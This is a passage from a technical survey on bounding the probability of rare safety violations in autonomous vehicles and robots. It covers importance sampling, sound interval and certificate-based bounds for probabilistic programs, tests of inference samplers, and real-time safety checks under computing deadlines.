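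### Importance sampling and learned proposals

Importance sampling changes the simulator so that violations become common. It then weights each violating run by its probability density under the original simulator divided by its density under the changed one (the proposal), as with custom proposals in a particle filter. Runs without a violation get weight zero, and the average weight over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the violation probability.

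For example, suppose a car leaves its lane whenever a normally distributed sensor error exceeds four standard deviations to the right. The probability of this is 0.000032. Plain simulation needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%. If the proposal centres the error on four standard deviations, about 450 runs are enough.

The ideal proposal is the distribution of runs given that a violation occurs. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that a single run from it would give the exact violation probability, but that constructing it requires already knowing that probability. The cross-entropy method approaches this proposal in stages by repeatedly simulating a batch of runs, selecting the most dangerous ones and fitting a new proposal to them. Sarkar and Czarnecki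 report that for cars cutting into a lane, their method, which searches over driving styles, was about 10,000 times faster than plain simulation and a third faster than cross-entropy. In aviation, engineers use importance sampling to estimate how often aircraft with a collision avoidance system would still come dangerously close, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

If a proposal misses one kind of failure, the reported standard error does not reveal the omission. Suppose the car also leaves its lane when the error exceeds four standard deviations to the left. The true probability doubles to 0.000063, but the proposal centred on the right produces such an error only about six times in 10^16 runs. The estimate stays at 0.000032 and its reported standard error stays at 10%, because the software calculates the standard error only from the sampled runs.

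*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen with high probability. In the paper's two-dimensional test, failures lay in two separate regions. Cross-entropy with a single bell curve found only one of them and gave estimates about 50% too low, even though the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low on the same problem.

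Learned proposals can also concentrate on violations that hardly ever occur in the original simulator. This apparently happened in Innes and Ramamoorthy's test on holding up traffic, where the cross-entropy method generated more violations at each stage but its estimate of their probability fell. Long runs make the problem worse because a run's weight is a product with a factor for every random draw. If each of 40 draws is half as probable in the original simulator as in the proposal, the weight is about one in a trillion. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), an earlier study by the same two researchers, reported efficient estimates from learned proposals for automated braking, so success on one driving task is weak evidence of success on another.

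Several proposals together can cover several kinds of failure. Corso and colleagues train a family of proposals by reinforcement learning. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) adds a term that pushes the proposals apart, so that they do not all cover the same failures. It reports accurate estimates on difficult test problems without advance knowledge of where the failures lie. Spreading the proposals makes it less likely that a failure region is missed, but does not guarantee that none is missed.

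### Upper bounds from weighted runs

Engineers need an upper bound on the violation probability to approve a system, and an unbiased estimate alone does not provide one. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, justify confidence intervals based on the normal distribution for splitting estimates. Their result holds in the limit of a large population of runs, and it assumes that every replacement run is an exact, independent draw from the distribution of runs beyond the current level.

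Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give a bound for importance sampling that holds for a finite number of runs. They draw each run from a dangerous proposal with probability α and from the original distribution otherwise. This is a defensive mixture, and it keeps every weight below W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − δ, the violation probability is then at most

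average + √(2V ln(2/δ) / N) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1))

where N is the number of runs, and the average and the variance V are those of the weighted results. The bound requires independent runs, densities that the computer can evaluate and a proposal fixed before these runs begin. It remains valid if the proposal misses a kind of failure, because the last term allows for violations that no run has shown.

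Because of that term, certifying a limit of 0.001 with α = 0.5 and 95% confidence takes at least 17,200 runs, even if none contains a violation. Plain simulation needs only 2,995 runs without a violation. The weighted bound is more useful when violations do appear and the true risk lies just below the limit. In Dietrich and colleagues' test of a simulated quadrotor, a million runs gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain simulation, both at 99.9999% confidence. The true value was about 0.0137. On a cruise-control problem with a failure probability of 0.008, the error of their bound shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while that of plain simulation shrank as 1/√N. Both systems fail about once in 100 runs, so these tests provide little evidence about very rare violations.

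The same inequality applies to independent repetitions of splitting, since every estimate lies between 0 and 1. But certifying a limit of 0.0001 would take at least 86,000 repetitions of the full algorithm, whereas about 30,000 plain simulation runs are enough if none of them contains a violation.

Any method for finding rare violations needs many simulations unless it uses information about where the violations lie. Suppose all possible runs fall into 10,000 equally probable groups, and one group, equally likely to be any of them, contains every violation. Each simulation examines one group, so a 95% chance of finding the violations requires at least 9,500 simulations, however they are chosen. Splitting and importance sampling need fewer only when the closeness measure or the proposal contains correct information about the violations.

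Arief and colleagues assume orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a combination of disturbances causes a violation, making any of them more extreme still causes one. So if a run is safe, all milder combinations are safe too. Their method treats every combination not proved safe in this way as a violation. It uses a neural network to simplify the boundary of this region while keeping every violation inside, then estimates the region's probability by importance sampling. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate is at least 1 − ε times the true probability of a violation, so dividing it by 1 − ε gives an upper bound. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) adds a corresponding lower bound, which shows how loose the upper bound is.

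In Arief and colleagues' driving test, a car follows a vehicle whose driver accelerates and brakes at random for 60 seconds. They estimate that checking for a crash probability below one in 100 million would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months of plain simulation. The proof also assumes normally distributed disturbances, and they describe this scenario as only close to monotone. Many traffic situations are further from monotone. For example, a pedestrian who walks faster may reach the car's path in time to be hit, but one who walks even faster may cross before the car arrives.

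### Searching for a failure

Falsification searches for any run that breaks the constraint. Adaptive stress testing, a variant first used on aircraft collision avoidance systems, searches for the most probable such run. Both can reveal faults for engineers to repair, but neither measures how often the system fails.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for failures in a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and random noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 ordinary simulation runs. They then used adaptive stress testing, which trains a second program to choose the noise, and 94.6% of 300 test runs ended in a collision. Another method, which repeatedly retrains a generative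 model on the most dangerous noise it has produced, caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but with much more probable noise and more variety.

The 94.6% measures how well the search program learned to cause collisions. Warner and colleagues do not estimate a failure probability. The only bound their experiment supports comes from the 2,000 collision-free runs, which show with 95% confidence that the collision probability is at most 0.0015 per cut-in under the assumed noise. They chose that noise to represent the largest errors a sensor specification would allow and did not measure it on a real truck.

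The number of failures found is not a reliable measure of risk either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 test scenarios of which only four were distinct. The others differed in objects that did not affect how the car drove. It also criticises studies that report failure rates without a measure of statistical validity. A search that finds nothing may have stopped too early or kept returning to one part of the search space. Corso and colleagues warn that even a successful search can keep finding a single kind of failure.

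The failures found by a search can still make an estimate more efficient. Engineers can use a defensive mixture, drawing half the samples from a distribution concentrated around those failures and the other half from the original distribution. If the search missed a kind of failure, the upper bound remains valid, but many more runs are needed to make it small.

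## Bounds computed without sampling, and what they reveal about samplers

Sampling can miss a kind of failure because it tries only some of the possible runs. GuBPI, the tool that Beutner and colleagues built to compute sound bounds, covers every run by executing the program on ranges of values. Dividing the pedestrian's distance into cells in the robot example was a simple version of this, but it started from a posterior worked out by hand, whereas GuBPI works directly from the program and handles the observations itself.

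### Running a program on intervals

GuBPI divides the range of each random draw into intervals. A box consists of one interval for each draw and represents all the runs whose draws fall inside those intervals. The tool executes the program on each box with interval arithmetic, where, for example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. An observation multiplies a run's weight by a likelihood, so the weight becomes an interval too.

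In one box of the robot program, the pedestrian is walking and starts between 4.4 and 4.8 metres away. This box has a prior probability of 0.012. The smallest gap is between 0.9 and 1.3 metres, so the box contains both safe and unsafe runs. The likelihood of the rangefinder reading ranges from 0.62 to 0.80. The box therefore adds between 0 and 0.012 × 0.80 = 0.0096 to A, the total weight of the violating worlds.

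Two sums over the boxes give the bounds on A:

- For the lower bound, add the prior probability times the lowest weight for each box in which every run violates the constraint.
- For the upper bound, add the prior probability times the highest weight for each box in which some run might violate it.

The same sums for the safe runs give bounds on B, and the earlier formula for a ratio of two bounded weights then gives bounds on the risk. The robot's risk lies between 0.007 and 0.11 when computed with cells 0.4 metres wide, and between 0.023 and 0.030 with cells 0.04 metres wide. The true value is 0.026. These ranges are wider than the ones computed from the finished posterior because the likelihood now also varies within each cell.

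Beutner and colleagues prove that the lower bound is sound if no two boxes overlap, and the upper bound if the boxes together cover all runs except a set of probability zero. They also prove that the bounds can be made as close to the true value as desired if the program finishes with probability 1 and meets some technical conditions. One condition is that the program uses a drawn value at most once in each test, likelihood or result, because interval arithmetic treats two uses of the same value as unrelated numbers. If x lies between 0 and 1, it computes x − x as [−1, 1]. Smaller boxes narrow this range, but it always includes 0, so interval arithmetic can't decide whether x − x is positive.

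A finite number of boxes may also give an infinite upper bound. This happens if the likelihood has no upper limit, for example when the program infers a sensor's standard deviation and allows values arbitrarily close to zero.

The main obstacle is the number of boxes. With 20 intervals per draw, two draws need 400 boxes and ten draws need about 10^13. When the tests and likelihoods depend on weighted sums of the draws, GuBPI can divide the ranges of those sums instead, which usually takes far fewer pieces. It still works poorly on programs with many draws or branches.

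On 18 queries about programs without observations, GuBPI took between 0.18 and 124 seconds, and most of its bounds were very tight. Three of the results contradicted those of an earlier tool that was also meant to compute guaranteed bounds. Such contradictions can occur because a proof that a method is sound does not rule out mistakes in the software that implements it. For one query, the earlier tool put the probability between 0.55 and 0.56, and GuBPI put it between 0.0003 and 0.0004. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI.

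### Two samplers that disagreed

GuBPI's best-known test is to infer where a lost pedestrian started walking. The pedestrian starts between 0 and 3 kilometres from home on a long road and repeatedly walks a random distance of up to one kilometre in a random direction until they reach home. A step counter then shows a total of 1.1 kilometres, with a standard error of 0.1 kilometres.

This is hard for inference software because the number of steps has no limit and its average is infinite. Beutner and colleagues tried two standard algorithms, importance sampling in the language Anglican and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Pyro. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that uses gradients to choose its moves. The two algorithms gave clearly different distributions for the starting point.

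GuBPI computed sound bounds in 84 minutes. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result fell outside them, so it was wrong. The importance sampling result fell inside them, so it is plausible but not proven correct.

GuBPI could bound an unlimited walk because long walks have almost no weight in this example. It follows the loop to a chosen depth, then infers a range for the result and weight of every possible continuation. A pedestrian who has walked 2 kilometres without reaching home will end with a total of at least 2 kilometres, so the likelihood of a reading of 1.1 kilometres is at most about 10^-17, however the walk continues.

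Simply cutting off an unbounded loop after a fixed number of rounds can give the wrong posterior. Beutner and colleagues found programs that did this in the example collection of the exact inference system PSI. In one, the computed distribution had a false spike at 10, the cut-off.

Zaiser and colleagues later reported that the Pyro error came from an undocumented assumption in the inference algorithm. The assumption seems to be that every run makes the same number of random draws, but the pedestrian's walks differ in length. Taking more samples would not have corrected the result. A safety program can break the same assumption, for instance by simulating a braking car with a random disturbance at each step until the car stops.

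### Counting the runs that have not finished

For discrete programs with loops, Zaiser and colleagues use a much simpler bound. They calculate the first few rounds of the loop exactly, then find the total probability of the runs that haven't finished, which they call the residual mass. They count all of these runs as violations to get the upper bound on the risk, as in the earlier example that cut off the number of pedestrians, and count none to get the lower bound.

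Suppose a robot repeats a manoeuvre. Each step violates the safety constraint with probability 0.001, and otherwise the robot stops safely with probability 0.1. A run therefore continues past each step with probability 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.8991. After 50 steps, the probability of a violation so far is 0.00986, and the probability that the robot is still going is 0.0049. The total risk therefore lies between 0.00986 and 0.0148, which doesn't establish whether it is below a threshold of 0.012. After 100 steps, the probability that the robot is still going is only 0.000024, so the risk lies between 0.00991 and 0.00994 and the manoeuvre can be allowed. Computing 58 steps is enough to show that the risk is below the threshold.

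Observations also reject some runs. Let L be the probability of the runs that have violated the constraint and fit the observations, F the probability of the rejected runs, and R the residual mass. Then

L / (1 − F) ≤ p ≤ (L + R) / (1 − F − R)

The upper limit can be looser than necessary. In Mossel's die puzzle, consider the probability that the first throw was a 6, given that every throw was even. After two throws, L is 1/6, F is 2/3 and R is 1/9, so the formula gives an upper limit of 5/4, which is useless for a probability. Bounding the weight of the runs that start with a 6 separately from the weight of the others gives a tighter limit. The first weight is at most 1/6 + 1/9 = 5/18 and the second is at least 1/18, so the probability is at most 5/6, compared with a true value of 2/3.

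Diabolo, the tool by Zaiser and colleagues, took 0.0008 seconds to compute bounds for the die puzzle, while GuBPI took 156 seconds to produce the same bounds. For a random walk, Diabolo took 0.002 seconds and GuBPI took 90. Diabolo is faster because it handles fewer kinds of program. Its variables are non-negative whole numbers, it has no continuous distributions, and an observation either holds or rejects the run.

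### Bounding every later round at once

The residual mass does not bound averages, such as the expected number of steps, because the unfinished runs could last any length of time. Zaiser and colleagues therefore developed a second method, which bounds all rounds together as a geometric series.

The method assigns an amount to every state. The amounts must be at least as large as the starting probabilities, and one round of the loop must turn the amounts in the running states into at most c times the original amounts, for some c below 1. The totals over all rounds are then at most the original amounts times

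1 + c + c² + … = 1 / (1 − c)

For the robot's manoeuvre, we assign 1 to "running", 0.00111 to "violated" and 0.111 to "stopped". One round turns the running amount of 1 into 0.8991 running, 0.001 violated and 0.0999 stopped. Each of these is 0.8991 times the amount assigned, so c is 0.8991. The risk is at most 0.00111 / (1 − 0.8991), or about 0.0110. This bound is slightly above the true risk of 0.0099 but below the threshold of 0.012, and computing it takes no unrolling.

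When a variable such as a step counter can grow without limit, Diabolo looks for amounts, one for each value of the variable, that eventually fall by a constant factor from one value to the next. These amounts give bounds on averages and on the probability of very large values. For the die puzzle, Diabolo proved in 0.15 seconds that the average number of throws is between 1.499 and 1.501.

Zaiser and colleagues collected 43 programs with loops to find out how often such a bound exists. Diabolo found one for 37 of them, in at most three seconds each. Five others have no such bound, and one timed out. The method can work only if long runs become exponentially rare. The lost pedestrian's walk would fail this condition, since its average length is infinite. The bounds can also be extremely loose. For a random walk in three dimensions, Diabolo could only place the average length between 9.4 and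 685,000 steps.

### Certificates that need no unrolling

A certificate proves an upper limit on the risk by giving each state a value. For the robot's manoeuvre, give the value 1 to a violation, 0 to a safe stop and 0.01 to every state in which the robot is still running. The expected value after one more step is

0.001 × 1 + 0.0999 × 0 + 0.8991 × 0.01 = 0.009991

This is no more than 0.01, so the average value never rises as the program runs. At any later time, the average is at least the probability that a violation has occurred, because violating runs have the value 1 and no run has a negative value. The average started at 0.01, so the risk is at most 1%, however long the manoeuvre lasts.

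With 0.0099 in place of 0.01, the certificate is not valid, because the expected next value is 0.009901, which is more than 0.0099. The smallest value that passes the check is 0.00991, the exact risk.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) state the general rule in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*. Let I be the set of states in which the system should remain, and let V be a nonnegative function of the state. If V is a supermartingale inside I and at least 1 outside it, then the probability of ever leaving I is at most the expected value of V at the start. Control engineers call such a function a stochastic barrier certificate.

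Certificates can succeed where unrolling is useless. Suppose a robot's distance from a ledge grows by one centimetre with probability 0.51 at each step and shrinks by one centimetre with probability 0.49, and the robot falls at distance 0. Most runs drift away from the ledge and never end. After any number of steps, every run has either fallen or is still going, so the residual-mass upper bound is always exactly 1. The certificate

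V(x) = (49/51)^x

gives a much better answer. It is 1 at the ledge, and its expected next value equals its current value at every other distance. The risk from a distance of 173 centimetres is therefore below 0.001, for all future steps.

A second certificate can prove that something will happen. Abate and colleagues use a random walk with the same probabilities to show that a walk starting at 10 reaches 0 with probability at least 0.62. One function shows that the walk reaches 50 with probability at most 0.38. Another, the distance to 50, shrinks by 0.02 per step on average while the walk is between 0 and 50. A non-negative number can't shrink on average forever, so a walk that never reaches 50 must end at 0. The true probability is 0.67, and replacing 50 with a larger number brings the bound closer to it.

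Abate and colleagues extend this combination to all of linear temporal logic, the language of "always", "eventually" and "until". They also prove that suitable regions exist with bounds as close to the true probability as desired, though the proof does not make a good certificate easy to find.

### Searching for a certificate

Most automatic tools search for a polynomial certificate. They write a polynomial with unknown coefficients, such as a × position + b × speed + c, turn the certificate's conditions into constraints on those coefficients, and pass them to a solver. The search by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy can choose a controller's parameters at the same time, producing both a controller and a proof about it.

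Polynomials work poorly for systems whose state is unbounded. In the ledge example, only a constant polynomial can satisfy the conditions over all distances. Any other non-negative polynomial eventually grows with distance, and because the robot tends to drift outwards, the polynomial's expected value then rises. The constant must be at least 1, so it gives no useful bound on the probability.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) met the same difficulty with the lost pedestrian in *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving*. Their polynomials bound the expected final weight of a run, so the method suits programs with observations. Without limits on the position or the distance walked, even high-degree polynomials gave only trivial constants. They therefore stop the program when either exceeds 5 kilometres and bound the rest separately. A total of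 5 kilometres has a likelihood of at most 2.1 × 10^-330, so stopping there loses almost nothing. They also divide the starting points into short ranges and find a separate polynomial for each.

The bounds for the pedestrian were comparable to GuBPI's and took two-thirds of the time to compute. On other programs the method was up to 15 times faster. It can also handle loops in which an observation multiplies the weight by more than 1, which GuBPI could not. Precise sensors can cause this because their likelihood densities can exceed 1, reaching about 8 per metre for a rangefinder with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres.

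Temporal requirements are harder. In *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) bound the probability that one temporal property holds given that another does, such as "the speed stayed low throughout, given that the alarm eventually sounded". Their tool, TPInfer, translates each property into an automaton, a small state machine that follows the run. It then searches for two certificates, one for the automaton states that the run should visit only finitely often and one for those it should visit infinitely often. They tested it on five small programs with unlimited loops. The table shows four of the results, all for properties without conditioning.

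| Program | Property | Simulation | Proved range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ex3 | b is eventually 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 17 minutes |
| ex3 | b is eventually 0, and n eventually reaches 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.37 | 8 hours |
| Random walk | n eventually reaches 4 | 0.109 | 0.020 to 0.110 | 26 minutes |
| Random walk | x never exceeds 5, and n eventually reaches 4 | 0.107 | 0.095 to 0.250 | 52 minutes |

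Conditioning widens the ranges. In one case the simulated probability was 0.40 and the proved range was 0.26 to 0.71. Ranges this wide cannot establish whether a probability is below a threshold of 0.001, and the computation is too slow to use in a moving vehicle.

TPInfer's last step is also questionable because it multiplies the bounds for the two kinds of visits. If the visits depend on each other, the product can be too high to be a valid lower bound, as it was for the drone flying through a gap.

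Rounding is another source of error. Both polynomial methods rely on numerical solvers, and according to the 2023 paper, numerical errors in these solvers can make its bounds unsound. TPInfer sometimes returned lower bounds above the simulated probability, such as 0.508 for a probability of 0.5, which its developers attribute to limited floating-point precision. To avoid this problem, Diabolo tightens the constraints slightly, uses a fast numerical solver to find a candidate solution, and then checks the candidate against the original constraints in exact fractions. Rounding errors can still make Diabolo reject a valid solution, but they cannot make it accept an invalid one.

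Engineers can also write the certificate themselves and check it with a program verifier such as Caesar, which handles probabilistic programs. *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (Schröer, Haase and Katoen, 2025) adds a tool called Brutus, which finds the parts of a program that a proof needs.

In one example, a computer sends a message along one of two routes, chosen by a fair coin. One route never loses the message, and the other loses it with probability 0.0005. The message must arrive with probability at least 0.99. Brutus shows that the proof does not need the coin's probabilities, because each route meets the requirement on its own. The same analysis could be valuable for a traffic program that contains guesses about other drivers, because a wrong guess cannot invalidate the result if the proof does not need that guess.

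Brutus can also expose a requirement that is too weak. Schröer and colleagues give a buggy program that is meant to pick one of n items with equal probability. Despite the bug, it satisfies the stated requirement that no item is picked with probability above 1/n. The analysis shows that running only one round of its loop would also satisfy this requirement, which strongly suggests that the requirement does not describe what the programmer wanted.

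### Testing a sampler when no sound bound is affordable

Usually, none of these methods can handle a program with hundreds of continuous draws, but engineers can compute sound bounds for a small version and check that their sampler's results fall inside them. Beutner and colleagues suggest GuBPI mainly for such tests, and it exposed sampler errors on programs simpler than the lost pedestrian. In one program with two separate clusters of probability, Markov chain methods usually find only one, and GuBPI's bounds show that the other exists. But a sampler can pass on the small version and fail on the full one, so statistical tests on the full program are also useful.

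Simulation-based calibration tests whether a sampler recovers values that the tester already knows:

1. Draw the unknown quantities from the program's prior, for example a pedestrian's distance.
2. Simulate sensor data for those values.
3. Run the sampler on the data to get, say, 99 posterior samples of the distance.
4. Count how many of the samples are smaller than the distance from step 1.
5. Repeat many times. If the sampler is correct and its samples are independent, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely.

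Too many counts near 0 and 99 mean that the sampler's distributions are too narrow. The test works on almost any program, but each repetition requires a complete inference run. Beutner and colleagues compared its running time with GuBPI's on three programs for which Pyro's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave wrong answers:

| Program | GuBPI | Simulation-based calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, one dimension | 39 seconds | 1 hour |
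| Two clusters, two dimensions | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Lost pedestrian | 1.5 hours | Over 300 hours |

Calibration becomes the faster method as dimensions are added. For the pedestrian example, a reduced version of calibration ran for 32 hours and was still inconclusive because successive samples were strongly correlated. The 300 hours is the estimated time needed to collect enough samples and keep only widely spaced ones.

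The test can miss errors in rare situations. Suppose a sampler never generates a pedestrian behind a van, and the program puts one there with probability 0.0001. In 1,000 repetitions, step 1 has a 90% chance of never producing such a pedestrian, in which case the test cannot detect the error. A sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior also passes, because its draws have the same distribution as the value from step 1. At the crossing, such a sampler would report a pedestrian with probability 0.1 whatever the detector showed. Testing a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood, can reveal this fault.

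In 2015, Roger Grosse, Zoubin Ghahramani and Ryan Adams devised a way to test a sampler on one simulated dataset by estimating the evidence from above and below. For the lower bound, the tester runs sequential Monte Carlo forwards and divides its estimate of the evidence by 20, as before. For the upper bound, the tester needs the hidden values that produced the data, which are known because the data were simulated. These values are an exact draw from the posterior, so the algorithm can start from them and run backwards to the prior. This gives an unbiased estimate of 1 divided by the evidence. Dividing 20 by this estimate gives an upper bound with 95% confidence. In practice, testers compare the two estimates of the evidence directly, and a large gap between them shows that the sampler is doing badly.

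For real sensor data, nobody has an exact posterior draw to start from, so the test shows only how the sampler performs on similar simulated data. The test is also insensitive to rare dangers. After two silent readings at the crossing, the evidence is 0.86461. A sampler that has dropped every world with a pedestrian would estimate 0.86436, only 0.03% lower. Any realistic test would accept that difference, even though the sampler's estimate of the collision risk would be zero.

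The effective sample size is the easiest of these measures to compute. The version for Markov chain Monte Carlo depends on how much successive samples repeat each other, instead of on weights:

effective size = number of samples / (1 + 2 × the sum of the correlations at all distances along the chain)

If the correlation between samples k steps apart is 0.99^k, then 10,000 samples contain about as much information as 50 independent ones. A low effective sample size reliably indicates that the estimates are noisy.

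A high effective size is much weaker evidence, as it was for the particle filter that had lost track of the pedestrian. A chain that never leaves one cluster of probability can also have an estimated effective size close to its number of samples. Starting several chains in different places can reveal another cluster if at least one starts near it. The effective size also depends on the quantity being estimated. A chain can explore positions well and still contain no violation. The violation indicator is then 0 in every sample, so its correlations and effective sample size are undefined.

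## Using the check while the system runs

Engineers can test a sampler for hours before a machine goes into service. Once in service, the machine has to repeat the safety check many times a second with new sensor data, which leaves little time for each computation.

### One control cycle

Suppose the car approaching the crossing makes ten decisions a second. Each decision takes four steps:

1. Read the sensors.
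2. Update the posterior over everything the sensors do not show directly, such as whether a pedestrian is present.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the violation probability of each candidate action, for example driving on, slowing down or braking.
4. Carry out the best action whose upper bound is at or below the risk threshold. If there is none, fall back on an action prepared in advance.

After one silent reading, driving on is still too risky, so the car starts to brake. A second silent reading a tenth of a second later brings the risk below the threshold, provided that two readings so close together have independent errors. The car may then drive on, having braked for only a tenth of a second.

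A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres during a calculation that takes a tenth of a second, so a plan that starts from the last measured position is out of date by the time the calculation finishes. The program should start each plan from where the car will be when the action begins.

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that computes the risk of each action in the time between decisions. For example, a service robot driving down a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. In the meantime, the shield computes how likely each possible next turn is to lead to a collision, accounting for all the ways the other robots might move before then. Earlier shields of this kind computed the risk of every action in every state before deployment, which is feasible only in small environments. Könighofer and colleagues tested their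 shield on a two-player version of the game Snake and found that it could compute the risks during play.

In the method from *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), most of the work happens before the machine runs. Engineers prove the main safety argument in advance, so in each cycle the system only has to update some estimates, test the proposed action against a formula and, if necessary, run the fallback. In the paper's experiments, the overhead from these steps never exceeded 15% during training.

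### What a deadline does to the bound

With plain simulation, the deadline determines the smallest risk that a check can certify. If the car's computer manages 20,000 runs a second, it completes 2,000 in a tenth of a second. Even if none of them contains a violation, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 0.0015, so no action can pass a threshold of 0.001 within that time, however safe it is.

An upper bound starts at 1 and falls as the computation runs. If it is still above the threshold at the deadline, the check has not shown that the action is safe, and the car must treat the action like any other undecided case. If the check instead allowed every action unless it had found a violation, it would allow everything whenever the computer stalled. Stalls are also most likely in dangerous situations, because at a crowded crossing the computer has more pedestrians to simulate and can complete fewer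 runs before the deadline.

Individual runs that miss the deadline should also count as violations. A simulator may slow down when objects come close together, so the runs that end in a collision can take the longest. Suppose the car starts 3,000 runs in parallel, and five are still unfinished at the deadline. If it drops those five, it has 2,995 runs without a violation, just enough to certify a risk of 0.001. If it counts them as violations, the upper limit is about 0.0035 and the action does not pass. Only the second calculation is valid, because the unfinished runs may be the ones that would end in a collision.

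The residual-mass bound already follows this rule. With an early deadline, it can make a robot refuse a manoeuvre that a few more steps of calculation would have shown to be acceptable. Refusing can itself be dangerous, as when a car brakes hard on a motorway whenever its computer is slow. Engineers therefore need to measure how often the check misses its deadline and include the risk of the fallback in the total risk.

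### Languages with limits on memory and time

Engineers write much aircraft control software in synchronous languages such as SCADE, whose compilers generate code that runs in bounded time and memory. In *Reactive Probabilistic Programming*, Baudart, Mandel and colleagues (2019) add `sample`, `observe` and `infer` to a language of this kind to create ProbZelus. In their main example, a robot estimates its position from an accelerometer and occasional GPS readings, uses the estimate to compute its next command, and feeds that command into the next estimate. They call this "inference-in-the-loop".

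ProbZelus can run an ordinary particle filter or use delayed sampling, which keeps an exact formula for a variable as long as possible and draws a value only when it has to. If the robot's position and the GPS error both follow bell curves, each particle can store a mean and a variance instead of a sampled position. A single particle then gives the exact answer. The original form of delayed sampling stores every past position, so its memory use grows with each step. The streaming version in ProbZelus deletes past variables the program no longer uses.

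A program still uses more and more memory if it keeps referring to the robot's unknown starting position, or if it draws new positions forever without observing anything. The programmer can prevent this by making the program draw values for old variables, which makes inference less exact. According to *Verifying Performance Properties of Probabilistic Inference* (2023), an automatic analysis of the program text can prove for many programs that memory stays bounded. The paper only predicts that similar proofs will become possible for the error of approximate inference.

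Baudart and colleagues compared streaming delayed sampling with a plain particle filter on seven benchmarks, each 500 steps long. On three of them, including the robot, delayed sampling reached the target accuracy with one particle. On two harder ones, the particle filter never reached it, even with 15,000 particles for a robot mapping its surroundings and 2,500 for tracking several objects at once. They stopped the test at those counts because the filter was already ten times slower than delayed sampling. The particle filter does less work per particle, so it can run two to four times as many in the same time, but this did not make up the difference.

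Programmers can also choose which variables to treat exactly. In *Inference Plans for Hybrid Particle Filtering* (2024), programs using these choices reached a target accuracy 1.76 times faster on average than with the default settings, and up to 206 times faster.

ProbZelus leaves the number of particles to the programmer. *Real-Time Probabilistic Programming* (Hummelgren, Becker and Broman, 2023) presents ProbTime, a language whose compiler chooses the number to fit the deadlines. In the paper's example of a train with automatic brakes, one task estimates the speed every 250 milliseconds, another estimates the position every second, and a third decides whether to brake every 300 milliseconds. Each task must finish before it is due to start again. The programmer states how much the accuracy of each task matters, and the compiler divides the computing time accordingly before the train moves.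 The researchers also ran a ProbTime program on a model car that located itself indoors and braked.

These languages control when an answer arrives and how much memory it takes, but they do not bound the answer's error. In a short ProbZelus program by Baudart and colleagues, a robot stops driving and begins its task once the estimated probability that it is near its target exceeds 0.9. If the true probability is 0.88 and the robot uses 1,000 independent particles, the estimate exceeds 0.9 about 2% of the time. If the true probability stays at 0.88 for 100 steps and the errors are independent from step to step, the robot will start too early about nine times out of ten.

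### Ten thousand checks

A threshold that seems strict for one check can be far too weak for a whole mission. A robot that checks ten actions a second makes 10,000 checks in less than 17 minutes. If each action has an independent risk of 0.001, the robot is almost certain to break the constraint at least once in that time. By the union bound, a threshold of 0.0000001 per check keeps the risk over all 10,000 actions to at most 0.001.

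Certifying such a small risk by simulation at 95% confidence takes about 30 million runs without a violation for each check. About one in 20 certificates could still be wrong. For 95% confidence that all 10,000 are correct, each can have at most a 0.000005 probability of being wrong, which requires about 122 million such runs per check.

A designer who wants to limit accidents rather than wrong certificates needs fewer runs. The probability that an action passes a test that requires n clean runs and then breaks the constraint is never more than about 1/(2.72n), however dangerous the action is. With 3.7 million runs per check, this limit is 0.0000001, so the probability that any approved action breaks the constraint during the mission is at most 0.001. But 3.7 million runs are still far too many to complete in a tenth of a second. Exact inference has a large advantage here because it computes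 small probabilities as quickly as large ones.

Overlapping plans also make the union bound looser than necessary. If each check covers the next two seconds and the car replans every tenth of a second, every moment falls within 20 checks, so the sum can count the same risk 20 times.

### Picking the best of 300 plans

A planner may compare hundreds of plans in one cycle. The one in the 2016 drone simulation drew 300 random points each time. Suppose a planner has 300 plans, each with a true violation probability of 0.002, and estimates each from 1,000 runs. About 40 of the plans will show no violations, and a planner that picks the lowest estimate will choose one of these and report a risk of zero. Each plan's estimate is right on average, but picking the lowest of 300 makes the reported risk too low on average.

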